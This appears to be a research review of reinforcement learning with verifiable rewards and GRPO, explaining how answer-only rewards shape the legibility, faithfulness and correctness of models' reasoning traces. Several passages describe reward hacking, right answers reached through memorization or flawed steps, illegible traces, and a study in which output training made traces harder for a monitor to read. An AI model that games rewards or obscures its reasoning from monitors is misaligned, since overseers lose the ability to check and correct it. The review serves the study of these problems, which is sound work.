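# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, legible model reasoning, and trust

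## What are verifiable rewards, and what makes reasoning legible?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes a response to a mathematics problem, for example, and the program returns a reward if the final answer matches an answer key. Training then makes responses like the rewarded ones more probable. Developers use RLVR to build models that write out their reasoning, sometimes for thousands of words, before they answer. The program does not check that reasoning, but a person who uses the model may well read it and may believe the answer because the reasoning looked sound.

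### From prompt to trace to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This loop does not separate reasoning from answering, so developers create the separation by prompting or training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a template that asks for reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. The text between the first pair is the reasoning trace, which much of the literature calls the chain of thought.

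The trace can help the model compute its answer, because every later token depends on it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, whereas some problems need more steps than others. Writing lets the model record a partial result and build on it for as long as the problem requires. They cite an idealized analysis in which a transformer (the standard network design) that writes *t* tokens can simulate any computation of *t* steps. This result shows what a trace makes possible, but on a particular problem the model may reach its answer without using the trace.

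### What a verifier checks

The simplest verifier checks whether the model's answer matches a known one. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), whose report *Tülu 3* gave RLVR its name, used one on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Their program extracts the last number in the model's output and compares it with the known solution. They also trained on instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and wrote a small checking function for each type of constraint. The full training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them math problems and half instructions with constraints.

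The usual verifier for programming problems is a set of unit tests. DeepSeek-AI compiled the model's code and ran it against test cases fixed in advance. Passing shows only that the code handled those cases, so the model can still receive the reward for code that fails on untested inputs.

Proof checkers are the strictest kind of verifier. When the model writes a proof in a formal language, the checker accepts it only if every line follows from what came before. But the formal proof is the model's answer, and the checker still does not check any informal reasoning the model wrote on the way to it.

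### The objective

Lambert and colleagues train the model to maximize an expected score minus a penalty. In slightly tidied notation:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,v(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

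Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the entire output, including both the trace and the answer. The model being trained is π_θ, where θ denotes its adjustable parameters, and the expectation is an average over the outputs it samples. If the model solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the first term equals α*p*, so the model raises it by solving the problem more often.

The second term penalises drift from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training stage. The KL divergence is the average, over sampled outputs, of the logarithm of π_θ(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model becomes more likely to produce text that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

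Lambert and colleagues used α = 10, and β = 0.05 for their final model of 8 billion parameters. At those values, the log-ratio for an output has to reach 200 before the penalty cancels the reward for one correct answer. Over 500 tokens, that means each token has become about one and a half times as probable as it was under the reference model (a geometric average). The penalty therefore allows fairly large drift, but when they lowered β and let the model drift further, its average score across a wider set of benchmarks typically fell. DeepSeek-AI set the coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest trained version every 400 steps, so its penalty measured drift from a recent version of the model rather than from the original.

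The score *v* depends only on the final answer in *y*, so two outputs with the same answer and different traces earn the same score. The wording of the trace affects only the penalty, which favours whatever the reference model would have written, clear or not. Developers also add small rewards for form. DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct use of the markers around the reasoning and answer, and Lambert and colleagues docked outputs that never ended, but neither addition depends on the content of the reasoning.

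### Rewards from preferences and rewards for steps

RLVR's objective comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would prefer. RLHF uses the reward model's score where RLVR uses *v*. Lambert (2025) classifies RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a form of preference fine-tuning, which is part of the "post-training" that follows a model's initial training on mostly web text.

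A reward model can score outputs that have no answer key, such as essays or advice. But its score is only an estimate, and a model under training can find outputs that score well without being good. This is called reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. DeepSeek-AI gave reward hacking as its main reason for not using learned reward models in its training on mathematics and code, along with the resources needed to retrain them. It did use them for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because it found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. The preference labels for its helpfulness reward came from another language model, not from people. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues got better and less noisy results from the verifier's score alone than from adding a reward model's score to it.

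A third option is a process reward, which rewards each step of the trace, whereas an outcome reward depends only on the final answer. A person or a model must judge the steps. Nwadike and colleagues mention PRM800K, a large collection of correctness labels for individual steps in solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. Process rewards can locate an error that an answer key would miss. DeepSeek-AI rejected learned process rewards for reasoning tasks for the same reasons it rejected learned outcome rewards.

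### Where the method came from

Lambert and colleagues named RLVR in November 2024, in a project of the Allen Institute for AI, and made it the last stage of a general recipe for post-training. They describe it as a simplified form of earlier methods that trained models on their own successful reasoning or on feedback from running code, and they credit earlier work with using the same right-or-wrong signal for mathematics. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH, a harder set, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 on GSM8K.

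*DeepSeek-R1* made the method widely known in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI applied RLVR directly to a base model, without first training it on human demonstrations of reasoning. RLVR raised the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's traces grew longer throughout training and were often hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed in a single response.

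### One problem, four traces

A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does she fill? The answer is 3. The table gives four traces that a model might write for this word problem. Because the example is invented, the model's inner workings in the third column are assumed.

| Kind of trace | Text | How the model reached its answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
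| Legible and faithful | "4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls. 48 − 30 leaves 18. 18 ÷ 6 = 3. The answer is 3." | Through the written steps, each feeding the next | α |
| Legible but unfaithful | "4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls. 48 − 30 leaves 18. 18 ÷ 6 = 3. The answer is 3." | From memory: its training data contained the problem, and the steps played no part | α |
| Faithful but illegible | "doz-4 mm. mm less tri-x, res hx-iii. The answer is 3." | Through the written steps, with "mm" doing the work of 48 and "tri-x" of 30 | α |
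| Plausible but wrong | "4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls. She sells 30, in bags of 6. 30 ÷ 6 = 5. The answer is 5." | Through the written steps, after a misreading of which rolls go into bags | 0 |

Every trace that ends in 3 earns the full reward. So would "12 ÷ 4 = 3", which is nonsense as a solution.

A trace is legible when a reader other than the model can follow and check it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores how easily the person who asked the question could follow a trace, from 0 for gibberish or a language other than the user's to 4 for text that is easy to follow throughout. The score does not measure correctness, so the trace that bags the wrong rolls would get a 4, while the one in shorthand would score near the bottom. A separate grade, called "coverage", measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning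 the user would need to reach the same answer. The shorthand trace could do well on coverage once somebody had decoded it.

A trace is faithful when it reflects the computation that led the model to its answer. The two traces with identical wording show why nobody can establish this by reading. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A researcher can instead edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. If the researcher changes "30" to "24" in the middle of the trace, a model that depends on its written steps should finish with 4 bags, while one that remembers the answer will still produce 3. Nwadike and colleagues propose a test along these lines. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, because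 every explanation simplifies the process it describes and would fail a strict standard.

A faithful trace can still be wrong. The trace that ends in 5 bags faithfully records a mistake. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace "valid" when each step is correct on its own and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

A trace is plausible when it reads as a convincing account. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an account can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. All the traces in the table are plausible except the one in shorthand. Plausibility is also the only one of these properties that a reader's impression measures directly. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the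 model's real reasoning. They argue that the worst case may be one in which that explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists readable language and faithfulness as separate conditions for overseeing a model through its reasoning trace. A trace can meet either condition without the other.

### Trust and warranted trust

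Asking people would easily show whether written reasoning makes them trust a model more, but not whether it should. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the model. A person trusts a model to do a specified task when they believe it can do the task and accept the risk that it will fail. The trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. For example, good interfaces and good models tend to go together because both cost money, but a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface would go on trusting it if someone quietly made the model worse. The paper proposes testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model worse, and measuring it again.

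For a single answer, warranted trust means accepting it if it is right and rejecting it if it is wrong. Suppose a reader sees 100 answers, half of them wrong, and without traces accepts 30 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The reader has made 50 correct decisions, 30 acceptances and 20 rejections. If adding traces leads the reader to accept 40 of each, acceptance rises from 60 to 80, but the number of correct decisions is still 50. If the traces instead lead the reader to accept 45 right answers and only 10 wrong ones, acceptance falls to 55 while correct decisions rise to 85. Someone who measured only acceptance would wrongly conclude that the traces helped more in the first case than in the second.

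One hope behind the interest in RLVR and readable reasoning is that training on verifiable rewards yields reasoning that people can read. This hope has some basis, since these models start out from human text and the drift penalty keeps them somewhat near their starting point. But no term in the basic objective rewards clarity. DeepSeek-AI also deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained, hypothesizing that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. That freedom also allows the model to develop reasoning that is harder to read.

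The other hope is that reading the trace helps people judge the answer. This matters most where no verifier is available, as when people ask a question because they don't know the answer. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues set two conditions for trust based on a model's reasoning: the user has to understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process has to match the user's prior idea of sound reasoning on the task. A layperson reading a proof in advanced mathematics doesn't meet the second condition, however clear and faithful the trace is.

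Reading an unfaithful explanation could also help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting random content words in the input when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would judge the outputs better with these highlights than without them, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

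## How does a reward for the final answer change the reasoning before it?

The verifier in RLVR scores only the final answer, but training acts on the whole output. Training makes a right answer more probable partly by making the reasoning trace before it more probable, whatever the trace contains. The training algorithm determines how much credit each part of the trace receives.

### Group relative policy optimization

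*DeepSeek-R1* and many later projects used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each output with other outputs for the same question.

1. The current model writes a group of *G* outputs for each question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. Each output gets a reward *r*. *DeepSeekMath* took this from a learned reward model. In RLVR it comes from the verifier, and is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
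3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Every token in the output receives that same advantage, whether it belongs to the trace or to the answer.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable where they occurred and tokens with a negative advantage become less probable.

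In the last step, the algorithm maximizes this objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

Here |*y*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in output *i*. The ratio ρ, which starts at 1, is a token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that generated the outputs. The clip limits how much the model changes in one round. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage beyond 1.2 times its original value does not increase the objective further. The last term is the drift penalty, applied to each token. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient β to 0.04.

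An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in the text. This network could in principle give more credit to the step that solved the problem than to the steps around it. But it is typically about as large as the model, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. GRPO replaces the second network with the group average, so every token in an output gets the same credit.

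### Four samples for one question

Suppose the model writes four outputs for the problem about the baker's rolls, and two of them end in the right answer, 3.

| Output | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| "4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls. 48 − 30 leaves 18. 18 ÷ 6 = 3." | 1 | +1 |
| "doz-4 mm. mm less tri-x, res hx-iii. The answer is 3." | 1 | +1 |
| "4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls. She sells 30, in bags of 6. 30 ÷ 6 = 5." | 0 | −1 |
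| "4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls. 48 − 30 leaves 18. 18 ÷ 6 = 4." | 0 | −1 |

The average reward is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right output gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets −1. GRPO therefore reinforces the clear trace and the garbled trace equally.

The opening sentence "4 trays of 12 make 48 rolls" is true and appears in three of the outputs. It receives +1 once and −1 twice, so the update from this group makes a correct step less likely. Accidents like this average out over many groups, as long as outputs with the correct step succeed more often than outputs without it.

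In the original objective, the push on each token also depends on the output's length. The objective divides by that length, |*y*ᵢ|, so each token of a 20-token output gets twice the push of a token in a 40-token output. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most software libraries for this kind of training now average over all the tokens in the group instead, so each token gets the same push and a long output gets more in total than a short one.

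The size of the advantage depends on how hard the question is for the model. For a group in which a fraction *q* of the outputs is right, as in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), the formula gives every right output an advantage of √((1 − *q*)/*q*) and every wrong one −√(*q*/(1 − *q*)). If one output in four is right, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are right, or all four wrong, the rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups during training.

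### Selection between styles

A style of writing can become more common during training even though every correct output gets the same credit, because one style may lead to correct answers more often than another. Suppose a model writes 80 of every 100 traces in plain English and 20 in a private shorthand, and that 60 per cent of the English traces and 70 per cent of the shorthand traces end in a correct answer. Of every 100 outputs, 48 are then correct and in English and 14 are correct and in shorthand, so 62 per cent are correct overall.

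GRPO compares each output's reward with that mean. English traces average 0.60, slightly below it, and shorthand traces average 0.70. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation (0.485) gives an average advantage of −0.04 for English and +0.16 for shorthand. The update therefore makes English less likely, even though most right answers came with English traces.

How fast shorthand replaces English under GRPO depends on the learning rate. The speed is easier to calculate for a simpler procedure, in which the model learns after each round to imitate its own correct outputs. Shorthand then makes up 14 of every 62 outputs in the next round, or 22.6 per cent, and every further round multiplies the odds of shorthand against English by 70/60. Shorthand passes half after nine rounds and reaches about 85 per cent after twenty. Accuracy meanwhile climbs from 62 towards 70 per cent, so a developer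 who tracked only accuracy would think training was going well. If the success rates were swapped, shorthand would gradually disappear instead.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, observed this kind of selection in real training. They trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text, in which each set of worked solutions had a recognizable format. They then applied reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, mostly using PPO. One 150-million-parameter model at first wrote 62 per cent of its solutions in one code format and 28 per cent in another, called TinyGSM. Within one pass through the training questions, it was writing mostly in the TinyGSM format.

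In most of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the format that was most accurate at the start came to dominate, as the toy calculation predicts. In one clear exception, they doubled the amount of a rival format in the model's original training data. The formats' starting shares hardly changed, but the rival came to dominate despite being less accurate, and overall accuracy fell. Training also made the output more uniform in details that cannot have affected the reward. For example, a model trained only on TinyGSM settled on one kind of quotation mark for the notes in its code.

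A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture as one of the 150-million-parameter models, moved towards solutions in natural language, which had been its least common kind. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model was probably better able to answer correctly in natural language, while the smaller one relied on simple code.

Among other simplifications, the toy calculation treats all problems alike. In the controlled tasks of *Select and Improve* (2026), the model learned to use the reasoning pattern that suited each problem, and the share of each pattern came to match the share of problems it was good for. A real model might keep English for some problems and use shorthand for others. The calculation also holds the success rates fixed, but a model gets better within a style as it trains, so English might catch up.

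It also allows only two styles. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes models that began with short chains of simple operations and, during reinforcement learning, compressed them into larger, reusable operations. If something similar happens in ordinary prose, a model could develop a style it didn't start with, in which several steps are packed into one. Chance also matters when groups are small. With four samples per question, 41 per cent of groups would contain no shorthand, and a style can gain only in groups where it appears.

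### What favours readable traces and what does not

One reason to expect readable traces is that GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes, and at the start of training the model writes mostly like the people whose text it learned from. GRPO cannot reinforce a shorthand that never appears in the samples, however efficient it would be.

The drift penalty, which the toy also omits, protects this starting point to a degree that depends on β. Suppose that training can change only the mix of styles and that a right answer earns 1. The mix that best trades reward against drift then has these odds of shorthand to English:

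$$\frac{\text{shorthand}}{\text{English}}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times e^{0.1/\beta}$$

The 0.1 is the gap between the two success rates. At β = 0.1, shorthand settles at 40 per cent of the traces. At the 0.04 of *DeepSeekMath* it settles at 75 per cent, and at 0.001 it takes over almost completely. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation roughly doubles the weight of the reward here, so the penalty would hold back even less.)

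Recent training runs often use a weak penalty. *Euston* (2026) set β to 0.001, the same value as *DeepSeek-R1*, and acknowledges that this leaves the model a lot of freedom to move away from its reference. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty to encourage exploration. A stronger penalty need not lower accuracy much, at least on small models. When Zhao and colleagues raised β from 0.001 to 0.01, their model kept some of its natural-language solutions and reached about the same accuracy on a single attempt.

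Hard problems also push the model to write down intermediate results, because it cannot solve them in a single pass. This pressure favours traces that carry information, whether or not a person can read them. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning tokens", the symbols a model produces and then computes with, from "reasoning text", the same symbols as an English reader understands them. The model's training on human text, rather than the difficulty of the problem, makes it write in English.

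If the model can take a shortcut, such as remembering or guessing the answer, it does not need to write out any reasoning, and the reward will reinforce whatever text happened to come before the answer. Guessing is easiest when few answers are possible. In *Euston* the answer was always True or False, so if the two labels were equally common, random guessing would earn the reward half the time. Some models trained this way have become less readable, and *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* documents nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters in their traces.

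### Spillover from the answer to the trace

Developers often want more from an answer than correctness, so they may also reward it for being brief or polite. These rewards can change the reasoning trace even when developers deliberately don't apply them to it, hoping to leave the reasoning as it was.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives two reasons why rewarding the final answer can change the reasoning trace before it. First, the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so an update that makes answers briefer may make everything the model writes briefer. Second, the answer depends on the tokens before it. If brief traces tend to lead to the brief answers being rewarded, the algorithm reinforces those traces along with the answers. The paper reports that training answers to look acceptable can make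 it harder for a monitor to detect from the trace what the model is doing, even though the training never scored the trace.

A bare correctness reward leaves little room for this effect, because it depends only on the answer's value, not its appearance. The effect also seems to have limits. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, says its results do not contradict earlier work that found no such effect where the model needed the trace to complete the task. Some of what disappeared in the experiments was reasoning the model could do without writing it down. The summary also describes the outcome in one of the three tasks as a change in the kind of reasoning rather than concealment.

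### Do the steps become more correct?

Correct steps, unlike clear wording, usually help the model reach the right answer. This gives the outcome reward an indirect hold on them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this observation into a theorem about GRPO. Let *c* be the share of traces that are correct, *a* the chance that a correct trace ends in the right answer, and *b* the chance that a flawed trace does. The mean reward is then *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*. Subtracting it from *a* and from *b*, and dividing by the standard deviation σ, gives the average advantages in a large group:

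$$\text{correct trace: }\frac{(1-c)(a-b)}{\sigma}\qquad\qquad\text{flawed trace: }-\frac{c\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

If 30 per cent of the traces are correct, and correct traces succeed 90 per cent of the time against 20 per cent for flawed ones, the average advantage is about +1.0 for correct traces and −0.43 for flawed ones. Correct traces gain as long as they succeed more often than flawed ones (*a* > *b*). Wen and colleagues call this condition the "logic prior" and assume that the model has acquired it before reinforcement learning begins. The arithmetic is the same as for the two styles, with correctness in place of wording. It gives readable traces no advantage over unreadable ones that are equally correct.

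Wen and colleagues note that the condition can fail, since a model may carry over biases or false beliefs that happen to produce right answers, and training would then strengthen them. They suspect this explains DeepSeek-R1-Zero's poor readability and mixed languages, but they do not test the idea. Easily guessed answers also weaken the pressure, because they raise *b* and shrink the gap.

One example shows how a flawed reasoning trace can earn full reward. A 2024 AIME problem asks about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-32B assumed without justification that the rhombus was a square. It then placed the diagonals' intersection away from the origin, contradicting the problem, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

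Right answers reached through faulty reasoning distort Pass@K, a common measure of the chance that at least one of *K* attempts at a problem gives the right answer. Yue and colleagues had found that models without RLVR training catch up with RLVR-trained ones on Pass@K as *K* grows, and concluded that RLVR only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. To exclude right answers with faulty reasoning, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its answer and trace are both correct. A smaller model checked each trace three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the model without RLVR training caught up on Pass@K but stayed clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts.

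The gain was much smaller, however, on two easier mathematics sets and absent on a third set with many physics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from a stronger model's traces before RLVR also showed no clear gap in mathematics.

Wen and colleagues also checked the reasoning traces during their own training run. After 400 steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly nearly every time, but for the median question only about 70 per cent of the traces behind those right answers were correct. The outcome reward can do little to correct the other 30 per cent, because once every answer in a group is right, no output has an advantage over another.

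All of these figures depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked many of its verdicts by hand and acknowledge that it makes mistakes. They also mention that scores may rise because the model learned to write traces in which this particular judge finds no errors, though the traces may still contain some.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, are more sceptical about what such scores show. They call a trace valid if it is logically sound as a whole, and coherent if a check of its steps finds no errors. Every valid trace is coherent, but a coherent trace may still be invalid. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using GRPO, then had GPT-4o check the traces for false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic slips and missing answer formatting. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85 per cent of its traces were coherent,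 compared with none of the untrained model's. On problems that both solved, up to 96 per cent of the trained model's traces were coherent, again a higher share than the untrained model's.

The comparison of 85 per cent with none is weak evidence because Samineni and colleagues gave credit for coherence only when the final answer was right, so the untrained model was bound to score zero on problems it had failed. GPT-4o also matched human labels in only 57.8 per cent of a test set, which makes small differences hard to trust. And because they never scored the coherence of traces with wrong answers, the experiment cannot establish their claim that RLVR improves coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions. The problems that both models solved provide more useful evidence, which is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that errors become rarer in traces that end in right answers.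 The two papers differ mainly on whether fewer detected errors amount to better reasoning.

### Traces that a program can check

A program can check reasoning written in a formal language, which removes the need for a fallible judge. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. (Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University produced both this paper and the coherence study.) The training traces recorded each operation of A\*, a standard search algorithm, on the maze. A program could then replay any trace the model wrote and mark it invalid at the first illegal operation, such as stepping into a wall.

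They also trained models on swapped traces, which paired each maze with the record of a search through an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path for the original one. The search records had the right form but were irrelevant to the maze being solved. On mazes without loops, a model trained on paths alone solved 10 per cent of the test problems, compared with 79.9 per cent for one trained on proper traces and 83.3 per cent for one trained on swapped traces. The gap between swapped and proper traces was wider on mazes made by placing walls at random, where models trained on them solved 89.1 per cent and 56.2 per cent of the test problems, respectively.

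Valmeekam and colleagues then applied GRPO to these models.

| Training traces and mazes | Solved before GRPO | Solved after | Valid traces among solved, before | Valid traces among solved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper, no loops | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Proper, random walls | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped, no loops | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Swapped, random walls | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

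The additional mazes the model solved after GRPO cannot fully explain the second row, even if they were harder and came with worse traces. The share of all test mazes with both a right path and a valid trace also fell, from about 46 to 39 per cent, so the model must have lost valid traces on some mazes where it previously had them, or stopped solving those mazes. With loop-free mazes the same share rose from 78 to 88 per cent, so GRPO does not always damage the steps.

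These results fit the theorem if its condition holds for some models and not for others. When invalid traces lead to correct paths about as often as valid ones, *a* − *b* is close to zero and training does not favor valid steps. The models trained on swapped traces had no valid traces to select.

It is unclear why swapped traces help at all. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters rather than their meaning. In a smaller experiment, they varied the fraction of training traces that they swapped, and accuracy first fell and then recovered as the fraction approached one. *State over Tokens* argues that tokens can hold the state of a computation without meaning what they appear to mean, which would also be compatible with swapped traces helping.

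The experiments show that a model can benefit from writing a trace whose apparent content has nothing to do with the problem, so an improvement in accuracy is weak evidence that the steps are sound. They are not enough to conclude that the meaning of a trace never matters. The models never learned English, they learned to write traces by imitation, and even a swapped trace contains general information about how searches through mazes go. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, but they warn that its unknown training data makes the result harder to interpret.

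### Support for the answer before training

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, asked whether the quality of a model's reasoning traces before RLVR predicts what the model will learn from the training. They measured how well the steps logically support the final answer, a property they call "reasoning faithfulness". This differs from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because steps can support an answer that the model reached in some other way.

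Rahman and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen and Llama models under poor conditions, such as very few problems or many wrong answer keys. With only eight mathematics problems to train on, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math took 302 steps to come within 1 per cent of its highest training reward. By then its score on the MATH-500 test set had risen by 29.7 points. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached the same stage in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points, but it had largely memorized the eight problems. The Llama models' training reward also rose at nearly the same pace regardless of how many answer keys they had corrupted, which is another sign of memorizing.

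Rahman and colleagues found that the Llama models memorized even though their outputs stayed more varied throughout training than those of the Qwen models. The Llama models reached right answers through steps that did not support them. Low support before training predicted memorizing, but variety alone did not. In terms of the theorem, such a model produces many flawed traces that still reach the right answer, so the reward does little to favour sound ones.

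The two families differ in more than how well-supported their answers are, since Qwen's developers had trained its mathematical models on far more mathematics. Rahman and colleagues therefore tried to change the outcome within one family. They fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama on either full reasoning traces or final solutions alone, using the same questions. Only the versions trained on full traces gave better-supported answers and later generalized under all the poor conditions. Extra training on mathematical text strengthened the effect but could not replace the traces.

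This makes it more credible that support plays a causal role, but it does not rule out the possibility raised by the maze experiments. A model fine-tuned on full traces learns both to write at length in a regular form and to write steps relevant to the problem. Comparing full traces with bare solutions cannot separate these effects. Fine-tuning another version of the model on traces borrowed from other questions could show which of them mattered.

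## Does the reasoning stay readable during training?

Since an outcome reward is indifferent to wording, only experiments can show whether traces stay readable in practice. The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI blamed R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese on its base model, which had learned from text in several languages. The company made two changes for the successor, DeepSeek-R1. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included some of R1-Zero's own traces, which human annotators had filtered and corrected. Then, during reinforcement learning, it added a language-consistency reward:

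$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words of the trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the trace}}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* adds this fraction to the other rewards. If a right answer earns 1, then a right answer with a 90 per cent English trace gets a total of 1.9, and a wrong answer with a wholly English trace gets 1. Correctness therefore matters most while the model still gets some samples wrong. Once every sample in a group is right, only the language reward differs, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns small differences into large advantages. For example, four right answers with traces that are 100, 100, 90 and 90 per cent English get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

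DeepSeek-AI tested the effect of this reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent. The reward prevented this decline, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

The reward only counts words, so a garbled sentence made of English words scores as well as a clear one. Mixing languages also makes reasoning mildly unreadable, though Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that bilingual people do it too.

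### Fourteen models on hard science questions

Arun Jose looked for worse cases in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). He gave 14 models the graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-235B, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. He classed the other four as non-reasoning models: DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models that had learned to imitate R1's traces.

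GPT-4o graded each trace in pieces of about 5,000 characters, giving higher scores to less legible text. Pieces that scored 3 contained some condensed phrasing, and those that scored above 5 were hard to follow. One R1 trace on a chemistry question began in ordinary English and ended in unrelated words from several languages, with the answer among them.

All the reasoning models except Claude sometimes wrote passages like this, then returned to coherent prose for the final answer. DeepSeek-V3, the starting point for both R1 and R1-Zero, almost never did, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause. Illegible passages were more common late in a trace. They were also more common on harder questions, even after he adjusted for trace length, so the traces would be less helpful on the questions where readers most needed them.

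Jose then tested whether the illegible text helped the model. He cut QwQ's traces at the first piece that scored 6 or more, gave the model only the part before the cut, and made it answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which he also describes as a 36 per cent increase in incorrect answers. Yet when he sampled 100 traces for each question, legibility was only weakly correlated with success on average (0.061), and the correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others.

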